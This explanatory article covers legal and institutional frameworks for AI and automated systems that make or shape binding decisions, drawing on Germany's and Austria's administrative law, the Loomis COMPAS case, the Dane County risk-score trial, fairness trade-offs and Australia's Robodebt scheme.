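# Governance frameworks for AI systems that make or shape binding decisions

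## What it means for an AI system to decide with authority

Governments, courts, arbitration bodies and employers use AI systems to help decide who receives a benefit, who waits for trial in jail, which company wins a contract and whom to hire. Some of these systems only advise an official, while others issue the decision themselves. In the United States, AI systems now make decisions about food aid, Medicaid enrolment and disability payments that can affect tens of millions of low-income people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026). A governance framework for such a system is the set of laws, procedures and technical checks that determines whose aims it serves, how its mistakes are found, who is accountable for them and who can stop it.

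A binding decision changes a person's rights, duties, money or liberty whether or not the person agrees, and it stands unless someone with the power to overturn it does so. If the tax office writes that you owe 300 euros in tax, you have a debt, which the office can collect once the deadline for objecting has passed. The same letter from a neighbour would have no effect, because the office's authority comes from a statute that gives it the power to decide and a procedure that it followed. A model therefore gains no authority by being right more often than officials are, but even a crude program can have a great deal of authority if the law attaches consequences to its output.

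### From advice to automatic effect

A hypothetical statute grants a housing allowance of 240 euros a month to any two-person household with a monthly income below 1,900 euros. An applicant's household of two earns 1,870 euros a month. A model extracts the figures from her bank statements, wrongly counts a friend's repayment of 90 euros as income, calculates a total of 1,960 euros and outputs "refuse".

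The housing office can use that output in four ways. It can show the output to a caseworker as advice, alongside the file, and let her decide. It can have the system draft the refusal letter for her to sign or rewrite, much as an AI arbitrator now drafts awards for a human arbitrator. In both cases the model is a decision-support system, which gives a score, recommendation or draft to a human who formally decides. The office can also make refusal the default, so the letter goes out after five working days unless a caseworker stops it. Or it can send the letter the same night without a human judging the individual case, which makes the refusal an automated decision.

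The same model makes the same mistake in every arrangement, but the consequence of the caseworker doing nothing changes. If the output is advice or a draft, no decision is made. Under the other two arrangements, the application is refused, and in practice the applicant has to notice the 90 euros.

An office may also let a system make favourable findings but leave refusals to people. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) reports, from the government's own impact assessment, that Canada's triage system for temporary resident visas automates some findings that an applicant is eligible, while officers make every refusal and the final decision on each application. Officers do not see the triage rules or the system's analysis, which is meant to keep the system from influencing them. A housing office that worked this way would have sent the mistaken refusal to a caseworker, but it might have let a mistaken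 grant through with much less scrutiny.

Formal position can mislead, though, because a caseworker who signs everything put before her has the power to decide but does not use it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment on this bias in which 2,784 participants did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they already thought well of AI.

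The size of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system, depends heavily on who is checking the system's output. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the general public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Participants made an identification, saw a system's recommendation and could then change their answer. The rate of switching to follow wrong advice was 9.0% among the public and 3.9% among the cadets. The experiment did not measure the other form of the bias, which is overlooking a problem because the system raised no alarm. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) includes nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not had experts doing tasks from their own field, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer.

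Training may help a caseworker review an algorithm's output, but less so when she has a heavy caseload, and even careful attention may not be enough. In a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes, participants decided pretrial cases with or without an algorithmic risk score. The score did not make them more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions. Meaningful human review therefore requires a reviewer with the authority, information and time to reach a different result, and on this evidence she probably also needs a reason to examine the output closely.

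### Delegation, discretion, reasons and review

Delegation is the transfer of decision-making power to another person or to a system. A parliament gives a housing office its power, the office authorises caseworkers, and handing the decision to software is a further transfer that, like the others, needs a basis in law. For example, Austria's General Administrative Procedure Act required a human to approve each decision, and the Federal Chancellery (Bundeskanzleramt) concluded in its notes on a reform bill that full automation was incompatible with that requirement. The lower house of parliament therefore passed a new legal basis on 23 September 2026. According to APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026), if a recipient objects within two weeks, the automated decision lapses and a human makes a new one. The bill text, available from Parlament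 Österreich, also requires an authority to publish online which matters it automates, and allows automation only in proceedings that begin after publication.

How much power a delegation hands over depends on the kind of decision. Under a fixed rule, the facts determine the result, as when the office must pay any applicant with an income below 1,900 euros. Discretion means the law leaves the authority several lawful options. If the housing statute also said that the office "may waive the income limit in cases of hardship", two conscientious caseworkers could decide the same file differently without either breaking the law. A system that applies the income limit only carries out a choice parliament has already made, but one that applies the hardship clause has to weigh one family's troubles against the budget and other families. Somebody must have settled, openly or by accident, how it weighs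 them.

The duty to give reasons requires an authority to state both the legal ground of its decision and the facts that brought the case under it. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) explains that this duty lets the citizen understand and contest the decision, and makes the institution responsible for what it issued. Describing the mechanism does not meet the duty, because an applicant cannot rebut "the model returned a score of 0.31" the way she could rebut "your income of 1,960 euros exceeds the limit".

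The timing of reasons also matters. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, traces the American rule that courts judge an agency on the grounds it invoked when it acted, and treat reasons supplied later with suspicion. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) proposes that AI systems should also have to give reasons for their decisions. This is hard for a language model because it can produce a fluent justification that doesn't reflect how it reached the result.

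Judicial review is a court's power to examine a decision and set it aside. Judges ask whether the authority had the power to decide, followed the procedure and considered the evidence. They do not normally ask whether they would have chosen the same option, and in technical fields they often lack the background to judge that. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* points out that they can still check whether the agency gave reasons and considered the whole record. Where a fixed rule applies, a court can also work out the right answer itself.

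### Germany's section 35a

Since 2017, Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue an administrative act (the German term for a binding decision in an individual case) entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits it and the case involves neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation. Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz* has the German wording. A margin of appreciation is latitude in judging whether a legal condition is met, as when an examiner grades an essay, and courts review such judgments only lightly.

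The section authorises nothing by itself, so each type of decision needs a further provision permitting automation. One such provision, *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, lets public broadcasters issue fee notices without human involvement, again only where there is no discretion. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) explain in *Germany* that this is meant to let lawmakers, not the administration, choose which procedures are suitable for automation. Lawmakers have chosen few, and the paper's examples are the broadcasting fee notice and vehicle registration.

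The same reform requires authorities to consider relevant facts that a party states and the automatic procedure would miss. If the housing applicant had written "the 90 euros is a friend paying me back", the office could not lawfully ignore her note because the software had no field for it. An automated decision made without the required permission is unlawful but usually not void, so it binds until someone overturns it. If the case called for discretion, the flaw is more serious and the decision may be void from the start.

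"No discretion" may not be the right boundary. Some decisions have only one lawful answer but still depend on the meaning of a phrase like "prevailing public interest". Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, drawing on scholarship from 2018, consider such phrases beyond the capability of algorithms. Language models have since weakened that objection, but it is still unclear who should interpret the phrases.

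On 2 December 2026 Bavaria's parliament voted to let AI take discretionary decisions for Bavarian authorities, according to Antenne Bayern's *Was darf KI?*. Until then, an official always had to take them. The bill, the Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Fünftes Modernisierungsgesetz Bayern* (2026), proposed a sentence permitting fully automated administrative acts without either of section 35a's two limits. The state government named grants, procurement, admission to markets and simple building permits as sensible first uses, according to the Bayerische Staatszeitung, and citizens can still go to court.

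### The case for machine authority and the case against it

Supporters argue that automation speeds up decisions, which matters because delay itself harms someone waiting for rent money. It can even make applications unnecessary. Austria already pays family allowance to parents who haven't applied for it, and its new law allows more procedures of that kind. Supporters also expect more consistent decisions, since the same program gives two households with the same facts the same answer, while two caseworkers might not. Florian Herrmann, who heads Bavaria's state chancellery, reminded parliament that human officials also make decisions that fail in court. Software that handles routine cases can give officials more time for unusual ones. Savings are plausible but hard to estimate. The Austrian government's own impact statement, the Bundeskanzleramt's *AVG-Novelle Digitale Verwaltung* (2026),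 states that no valid estimate of them is possible. Finally, a program cannot be bribed, so automation prevents corruption by caseworkers deciding claims, though not by the people who write the rules or enter the data.

Opponents object first that automated decisions are opaque. The legal scholars Calo and Citron, whose work *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) summarises, list what agencies can lose when they automate: comprehensible reasons, public participation in rule-making, and records good enough for a court to review. Without these, they think, citizens lose their grounds for accepting an agency's authority. Opponents also argue that consistency is no advantage when the answer is wrong. A caseworker who miscounts 90 euros wrongs one household, but a model can wrong every household with a similar transfer, as happened on a national scale with Australia's automated welfare debts. A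 third objection is that no person may be accountable for a decision. In the Austrian debate, the Green member Süleyman Zorba objected that the law leaves open who bears responsibility for mistakes. In Bavaria, the Social Democrat Horst Arnold predicted a flood of lawsuits, which would move the work to the courts instead of saving it.

Much of this disagreement arises because people have different decisions and different systems in mind. The digital rights group epicenter.works, a severe critic of Austria's law, accepts in its *Offener Brief AVG* that full automation can make sense for low-risk mass procedures that follow rules. It objects that the law treats a large language model like a fee calculator. The case for automation looks strong for fee notices, but it is much weaker for a hardship clause, where speed matters less and there is no agreed answer for judging whether the system is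 consistent or wrong.

### The four parts of a framework

A framework for machine authority has four parts. Value alignment means making a system pursue the aims and respect the limits set by its legitimate principals. For the housing office, those principals are parliament and, within the statute, the office itself. Safeguards prevent, detect or correct wrong decisions. They include testing, logging, human review, shutdown and impact assessments, which are structured estimates, made before use, of whom a system may harm and how badly. Legal accountability means an identified person or body must justify a decision, repair it and bear its legal consequences. Institutional structure is the arrangement of bodies that authorise, supervise, overrule and halt the system. It includes someone with the power to decide against using AI at all. The Federation of American Scientists finds that too many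 state leaders skip the question of whether to use AI.

These parts ought to depend on one another in ways that real cases can confirm or refute. An appeal, for example, should depend on reasons, because if the housing letter states only a refusal, the applicant doesn't know that she was refused over 90 euros. Austria's right to object is a partial exception, since it gives people a new human decision without requiring them to prove an error. But people seldom contest a letter that looks correct, and epicenter.works' *Beilage Offener Brief* argues that an objection requires someone to recognise the mistake. The group would rather let people insist on a human beforehand, a right that the government dropped from its bill. German taxpayers have a similar option, since they can ask for an official in a section of the tax return.

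Reasons, in turn, should depend on records. The office can tell the applicant how it reached 1,960 euros only if the system stored that figure and the transactions behind it when it decided. A duty to give reasons does not guarantee such a record. Brandes examined 25 statements that online platforms had filed under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires them to explain why they restrict content. In 18 of them, the platform gave no free-text explanation of why the item fell under the rule. A complete record can also be false, and in Brandes's tests a false record passed every automatic check.

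Liability should depend on a named decision-maker. The political scientist Bovens, whom Brandes quotes, describes accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum that can pass judgement, and may face consequences. A model cannot pay damages or lose a job. The provider, which makes the system, can blame the deployer, the organisation that uses it to make decisions. The deployer can blame the caseworker, who can blame the system's output. Unless the law specifies in advance which of them is liable, the applicant may spend longer working out whom to sue than proving the error.

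Testing should depend on a stated standard of a good decision. The income limit provides one, so testers can run a thousand old files and count the wrong answers, but the hardship clause does not. Bavaria's Digital Act, in *Art. 5 Digitalisierung von Staat und Verwaltung*, requires regular checks of fully automated procedures for suitability, objectivity and economy, but a tester can't use those criteria to judge whether the office should have helped a particular family. Someone first has to write down what counts as a good hardship decision, which is the work of value alignment. When a test or an appeal exposes the 90-euro mistake, correcting one file leaves every similar refusal in force until a body with the power to suspend the system does so and reopens those cases.

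## United States courts: a risk score placed before the judge

Judges have wide discretion when they sentence an offender or decide whether an arrested person waits for trial at home or in jail, and there is no agreed right answer to check their decisions against. In many American courts, they also have a risk score, a number meant to show how likely people with a similar record are to miss a court date or commit another offence. The tool that produces the score is a decision-support system, since nothing happens to the defendant until the judge acts. By 2016, some states, including Kentucky, required judges to consider a risk score at sentencing, while others let judges choose whether to consider one.

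### How a score is built and what the judge sees

Developers use records of people whom the courts released in the past to find which facts, such as earlier convictions or missed hearings, were associated with getting into trouble again. They give each fact a weight. For a new defendant, the program adds up the weights that apply and converts the total to a short scale.

The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is a simple score of this kind for decisions before trial. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. The PSA uses the defendant's age, current charge and criminal history, but not race or gender, and requires no interview. The judge gets a paper printout with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest, plus a flag if the risk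 of a violent offence is elevated. A second formula, the Decision Making Framework, combines the scores with local law, resources and policy to recommend conditions of release. The scoring is the same everywhere, but the recommendation can differ from county to county. County officials apply their own values at this second step when they decide how much risk is too much.

COMPAS, which courts use at sentencing as well as before trial, is more elaborate. Its maker, Northpointe, derives the scores from 137 questions that defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records, according to the news organisation ProPublica. The judge sees a chart with three bars, for pretrial, general and violent reoffending, each on a scale from one to ten. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) explains that the bars compare the defendant with a group of people who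 have similar histories, and do not give the chance that this particular person will reoffend. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections warns its staff that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and failures under supervision will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence.

### Loomis: a secret formula and a fair sentence

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with five offences as the alleged driver in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report that included three COMPAS risk scores, all of them high. The report carried a warning that the scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender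 went to prison. The prosecutor cited the scores as a factor in the sentence. The judge told Loomis that he was rated a high risk to the community on COMPAS, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history and the risk assessment. The two sentences totalled eleven years, six of them in confinement.

Loomis argued that the score had denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. Defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and he could not test the accuracy of COMPAS because Northpointe treats the weights as a trade secret. He also had a right to an individual sentence, whereas COMPAS describes groups. Finally, he objected that the score took gender into account, though nobody in the courtroom could establish how. The state believed the program compared men with men and women with women, while Loomis suspected that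 being male raised his score.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. On the trade secret, it reasoned that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, including a list of 21 questions with his answers, and could have corrected any mistakes in them. This answers only part of the objection. Loomis could have objected if the list had shown twelve earlier arrests instead of two, just as the housing applicant could object to the 90 euros, but he had no way to argue that the formula gave the arrests too much weight. On gender, the court held that including it made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on it. On the individual sentence, it held that a group score does no harm as one factor among several, though a sentence determined by the score would raise constitutional problems.

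The court therefore allowed the score within limits. A judge may use it to find low-risk offenders who could stay out of prison, to help assess whether someone can live safely under supervision, and to set the terms of that supervision. A judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat it as the deciding factor in whether supervision would work. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

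Every background report with a COMPAS score must now also carry a written warning that the maker has kept the weighting secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups, not individuals, and that some studies question whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk. The warning must also state that COMPAS was designed for corrections staff, not for sentencing, and had not yet been validated on Wisconsin's population. The state had chosen COMPAS as its standard tool in 2012, so officials had used it for four years without that check.

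Loomis's sentence stood, largely because the sentencing judge said at a later hearing that it would have been exactly the same without COMPAS. The court accepted this explanation even though it came after sentencing, and noted that the original transcript also showed the judge weighing the crime and Loomis's record.

Two justices agreed with the result but had doubts about the reasoning. Chief Justice Roggensack worried that the opinion used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably, and wrote that a judge may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to evaluate the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS works and got few answers, and that the court had earlier refused a brief in which Northpointe offered to discuss it. The judge remained accountable for the sentence, which a higher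 court could review, but no one in the case had to justify the score.

### Two measures of fairness that cannot both hold

Seven weeks before the ruling, ProPublica had published an analysis of COMPAS that made it the standard example of a biased algorithm. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) compared the scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants had received a low score, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

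Northpointe, now operating as Equivant, replied that ProPublica had ignored the groups' different rates of reoffending. Its *Response to ProPublica* defends COMPAS by a standard it calls predictive parity, under which a given score should mean the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found that the journalists' data mistakenly included too many reoffenders. Correcting this lowered the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% but had little effect on the disputed error rates.

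Both sides could be right about the numbers. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the reason in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), and it takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Take a group of defendants whom a tool sorts into high and low risk, and define four quantities:

- p is the share of the group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who do reoffend.
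- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rated low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool rated high risk.

As a share of the whole group, the reoffenders rated high risk are p × (1 − FNR). They make up a fraction PPV of everyone rated high risk, so for each of them there are (1 − PPV)/PPV people with a high rating who do not reoffend. Multiplying the two gives the false positives as a share of the group. The false positive rate counts them only against the people who do not reoffend, who are 1 − p of the group, so the last step is to divide by 1 − p:

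FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool's high ratings are right 60% of the time in each of two groups (PPV = 0.6), and the tool misses 40% of reoffenders in each (FNR = 0.4). The groups differ only in the share of people who reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 (p = 0.5) | 300 (p = 0.3) |
| Reoffend and had a high rating | 300 | 180 |
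| Do not reoffend but had a high rating | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500 = 40% | 120 of 700 = about 17% |

Among people who would not reoffend, those in group A are more than twice as likely as those in group B to get a high rating. This gap arises even if the formula leaves out race, because the groups reoffend at different rates (p). It disappears only if those rates are equal or the tool's high ratings are never wrong.

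A developer can close the gap, but only by accepting a different disadvantage. To lower group A's false positive rate to 17% while keeping high ratings equally accurate in both groups, the tool would have to miss about 74% of group A's reoffenders instead of 40%. If it still misses 40%, a high rating will be right about 78% of the time in group A and 60% in group B, so a judge who reads it the same way for everyone will misjudge one of the groups. Choosing among these options is a value judgment about how to divide the harm from mistakes between defendants who would have stayed out of trouble and the people whom other defendants go on to harm. Amsterdam had to make such a choice openly for its welfare fraud model. The public learned that COMPAS involved a choice only after journalists had collected the data.

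The formula shows that unequal false positive rates are compatible with equal predictive value, but not that COMPAS is fair or why p differs between groups. In practice p is measured from recorded offences, which depend on whom the police arrest as well as on what people do. If the police arrest members of one group more often for the same behaviour, that group's measured rate rises, and the tool can meet Northpointe's standard while giving the judge scores distorted by the difference in arrests.

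### The randomised trial in Dane County

A defendant's liberty depends on how the judge uses the risk score, which error rates don't measure. Dane County, Wisconsin, studied this in a rare experiment with the Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School. Soon after an arrest there, a judicial officer called a commissioner chooses between a signature bond, which releases the person without payment, and cash bail, which requires a deposit first. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioner and the lawyers received the PSA printout at about half the hearings, chosen more or less at random. Researchers then followed each person for two years.

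The commissioners did take the score into account. In one hearing reported by PBS Wisconsin, the prosecution asked for a $300 cash bond for a man with three pending misdemeanour cases and a missed court date, and the defence asked for a signature bond. The commissioner said it was a close call and decided to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment", which meant release. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), which reports the final results, shows that the score moved decisions both towards release and towards stricter conditions. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, 45% got a signature bond when the printout was available and 58% when it was not. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

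Yet the printout did not significantly change any outcome the county hoped to improve. In cases with the printout, 28% of people faced a new arrest or charge before their case ended, against 27% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Missed court dates, violent offences, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either. The one clear gain was in the first year's data, which covered 2,262 arrests. Greiner and colleagues found that bail types and amounts varied much less when commissioners had the printout, which gives some support to the argument that scores make decisions more consistent.

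Average outcomes can hide better decisions in some cases and worse ones in others. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) therefore asked whether the score helped the judge distinguish people who would commit a new offence from those who would not. They defined a mistake as either imposing cash bail on someone who would not have offended on a signature bond, or giving a signature bond to someone who went on to offend. The first kind cannot be identified in any single case, because no one can observe what a person given cash bail would have done without it.

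Random assignment avoids this problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 700 of every 1,000 arrested people would stay out of trouble if released on a signature. The coin flip makes that number about the same in both halves of the trial. If the judge gives a signature bond to 560 of them without the score and 550 with it, the number facing unnecessary cash bail rises from 140 to 150. Researchers can observe the 560 and the 550, so they can calculate the rise of ten without knowing the 700.

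The analysis used 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. Without the printout, the judge departed from the recommendation in just over 30% of cases, usually to be more lenient. The judge chose a signature bond in 195 cases where the formula favoured cash bail, and did the reverse in 89. With the printout, agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points, but the rate of mistakes did not change significantly, and the judge was no better at choosing which recommendations to reject.

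Following the recommendation automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed. Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for the difference, because nobody in the trial let the formula decide alone, but the range was narrow enough to support that conclusion. Which errors matter more is again a question of values, so they varied the weights. If unnecessary bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as a release that ends in a new offence, there is evidence that the judge's decisions were better. The evidence is ambiguous at lower weights, and they found no evidence that the formula was better at any weight they tried. They also gave the same inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, which was also harsher than the judge. Today's models are far stronger, but they would still have only a person's age and a few facts about their record to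 work with.

In an earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Imai, Jiang and colleagues found signs that the printout made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men with high scores, although gender is not an input. They used preliminary data and called the evidence suggestive. If they are right, a tool that ignores gender can still widen a gap between men and women through the way a judge responds to it.

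### Why a simulation promised so much more

Before the disappointing trial, a simulation had produced very encouraging results. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a machine-learning model on bail cases from New York City. They estimated that releasing defendants in order of predicted risk, lowest first, could cut crime by up to about a quarter without jailing more people, or cut jailing by about two fifths without more crime.

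Their method relied on some judges being stricter than others. Suppose one judge releases 90% of defendants and another 80%, and the court assigns cases more or less at random, so both see similar people. The researchers know what the defendants released by the lenient judge did next. They can use the model to select the riskiest of these defendants for jail until only 80% of all the lenient judge's defendants remain free, then compare the resulting crime with that under the strict judge.

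The simulation tested replacing the judge's ranking with the model's, while the Dane County trial tested giving the judge advice, which the judge did not follow in about a quarter of cases. The simulation also kept the jailing rate fixed and changed only who was in jail. Dane County's formula had its own threshold, which led it to recommend cash bail more often than the judge imposed it, so its recommendations could have been harsh even if its ranking was good.

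Kleinberg and colleagues also used a flexible model that could combine many details of a case, whereas the PSA turns a few facts into a score with six levels. In Dane County, those levels separated people poorly, since the rate of missed court dates rose only modestly with the score.

Perhaps the largest difference is in what the decision can achieve. A simulation of jailing can assume that a person in jail misses no hearings and commits no crimes outside. Cash bail has less effect because people can pay it and leave. Danser and colleagues estimate that the choice of bail changed the behaviour of only about 5% of arrested people. If so, even perfect predictions would have improved outcomes very little. They offer bail's small effect and the weakness of the score as their best guesses, not as settled explanations.

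Better results are possible when a score comes with other reforms. Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, adopted the PSA in 2014, and MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that it released more defendants without an increase in missed court dates or new charges. But the county changed several policies at once and was replacing an older risk score, so the result doesn't show what the PSA contributed.

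### Whether a human reviewer makes a flawed score safe

Loomis rests on the assumption that a judge who knows a score's defects will weigh it correctly. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that rely on similar assumptions, and concluded that the evidence is mostly against those assumptions. People follow bad advice and reject good advice, and explanations can increase their trust in a system even when it is wrong. Judges in several American jurisdictions have often overridden recommendations to release people, and some studies found them harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score.

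Green's second argument is that a review requirement reassures the public, so an agency can adopt a system that nobody would accept if it ran alone. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time and the department's leadership had chosen to use it.

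Loomis is one of his main examples. He argues that a score is useless if judges may use it only when other factors already support the sentence, and that a score meant to improve sentences has to change some of them. Roggensack's distinction between considering a score and relying on it is one answer, since a factor can add to a judge's confidence without deciding the case. But the distinction works badly in close cases, where a factor matters most. If a score tips the decision, as in the Dane County hearing, it has decided that case, however little weight it carries in general. The commissioner broke no rule, because Loomis governs sentencing and not bail, but a sentencing judge could hardly be that candid.

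One reply to Green is that people can learn to oversee a system if the work is set up properly, for example by having them record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Green accepts that this may help but doubts that it will be enough, because a reviewer who predicts less well than the system has to catch its mistakes. Another reply concerns the finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) raises the possibility that the design of the experiments partly explains this result. People learn whom to trust by finding out who was right, so an experiment without such feedback may underestimate how well they can work with AI. The gap between the West Point cadets and the general public also suggests that the choice of reviewer matters. For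 bail, though, feedback is hard to provide. A judge may hear about a released person who offended but never learns which of the people kept in jail would have done no harm, so experience alone may make judges too cautious.

Another reply is to use human attention more selectively. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested ways of combining people and AI in fact-checking. The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and sent the rest to people with its prediction, though showing them the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases. This arrangement could suit a housing office with a fixed income limit. It is much harder to defend in criminal courts, where an automated decision could take away someone's liberty and often no later fact can show that a sentence was right.

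In the Dane County results, the judge made fewer unnecessary demands for cash bail than the formula would have. This gives some support for keeping a judge, which Green also wants in decisions that need discretion, but not for adding the score. Keeping a judge also has a benefit apart from accuracy, because a court can require a judge to give reasons and can overturn the sentence. The EU's AI Act likewise requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

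Green would instead require an agency to publish evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works. The agency could not use the system until the public had reviewed and approved that justification. For decisions that need a lot of discretion, he would allow even a trustworthy algorithm only if rigorous research shows a benefit. COMPAS would fail because its weights are secret. The PSA's factors are public, so it would advance to the research requirement, and Dane County is unusual in having commissioned such research. But the county did not wait for the results. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), a memo from December 2019, announced that staff would print the score for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020. The finding that the score had made no difference to outcomes came four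 years later.

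## Australia: automated welfare debts and the rules that followed

Australia's Robodebt scheme often demanded payment of debts calculated by a formula without anyone reviewing them first, whereas in Dane County a judge reviewed the formula's result before it affected the defendant. Robodebt is the popular name for a programme that the Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits from clients of Centrelink, its welfare payments agency. It claimed A$1.7 billion from 453,000 people, according to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*, and many of them did not owe the money.

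Robodebt failed because its program applied a different rule from the one parliament had enacted. The scheme did not use machine learning. Its central step was simple division, and the benefit rules gave each person a correct amount that depended on their income. Decisions of this kind look like the safest to automate, and Germany's section 35a rests on a similar assumption.

### From an income record to a debt

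The process began with data matching. Employers reported each worker's annual pay to the tax office, while people on benefits reported their income to Centrelink every fortnight. The scheme compared the two sets of figures, as *Automated decision-making* (Johnson and Harradine, 2024) describes. A mismatch can point to an overpayment but can also have an innocent cause, so it is a reason to check the payslips.

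Before Robodebt, officials often got those payslips from the employer. The new scheme left that to the recipient. The department wrote to ask her to confirm or correct the figures, and if she did not reply or could not find the evidence, the system estimated her fortnightly income. A debt could therefore arise because she did nothing, much as a caseworker's inaction could let a refusal take effect in the housing example. Although the law required the department to establish that a debt existed, in practice the recipient had to prove that it did not. The scheme covered payments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to a summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a later public inquiry, so some people needed payslips from jobs they had left five or more years earlier.

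The estimate came from income averaging, which divides a year's income equally among its 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and receives benefits for the other 13. She correctly reports no income while on benefits. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100.

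| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight at work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| Income in each fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Income over the year | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
| Benefit due in each fortnight on benefits | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit due over those 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$650 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

The tax office's figure of A$26,000 is correct, and so is everything the woman reported. The debt comes entirely from moving half her wages into fortnights when she earned nothing.

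Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year, but people on benefits often don't. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the scheme for the Royal Commission, points out in Austaxpolicy that averaging worked especially badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't match. He had warned about averaging in 2017, and said in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that he could hardly believe at the time that the government was doing it.

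According to the Australian Greens, at the peak in 2017 the department sent 20,000 debt notices a week without explaining how it had calculated the debts. If recipients did not pay, the department could deduct money from their later benefits, take their tax refunds or pass the debts to a private collector. The New Daily (2026) reports that some people went without food and some took their own lives.

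### Why the checks failed

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging did not fit the legislation. The 2015 cabinet proposal nevertheless indicated that no change in the law was necessary. According to Kate Chaney MP's *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a general manager at the Department of Human Services had intentionally misled Department of Social Services officials while they were preparing the proposal. In 2018 an outside law firm also advised that averaging was unlawful, and the Department of Social Services left that advice in draft.

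The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends that proposals to cabinet include any legal advice on whether the proposals need new legislation. It also recommends that a department that receives draft legal advice either have it finalised within three months or record why it was not.

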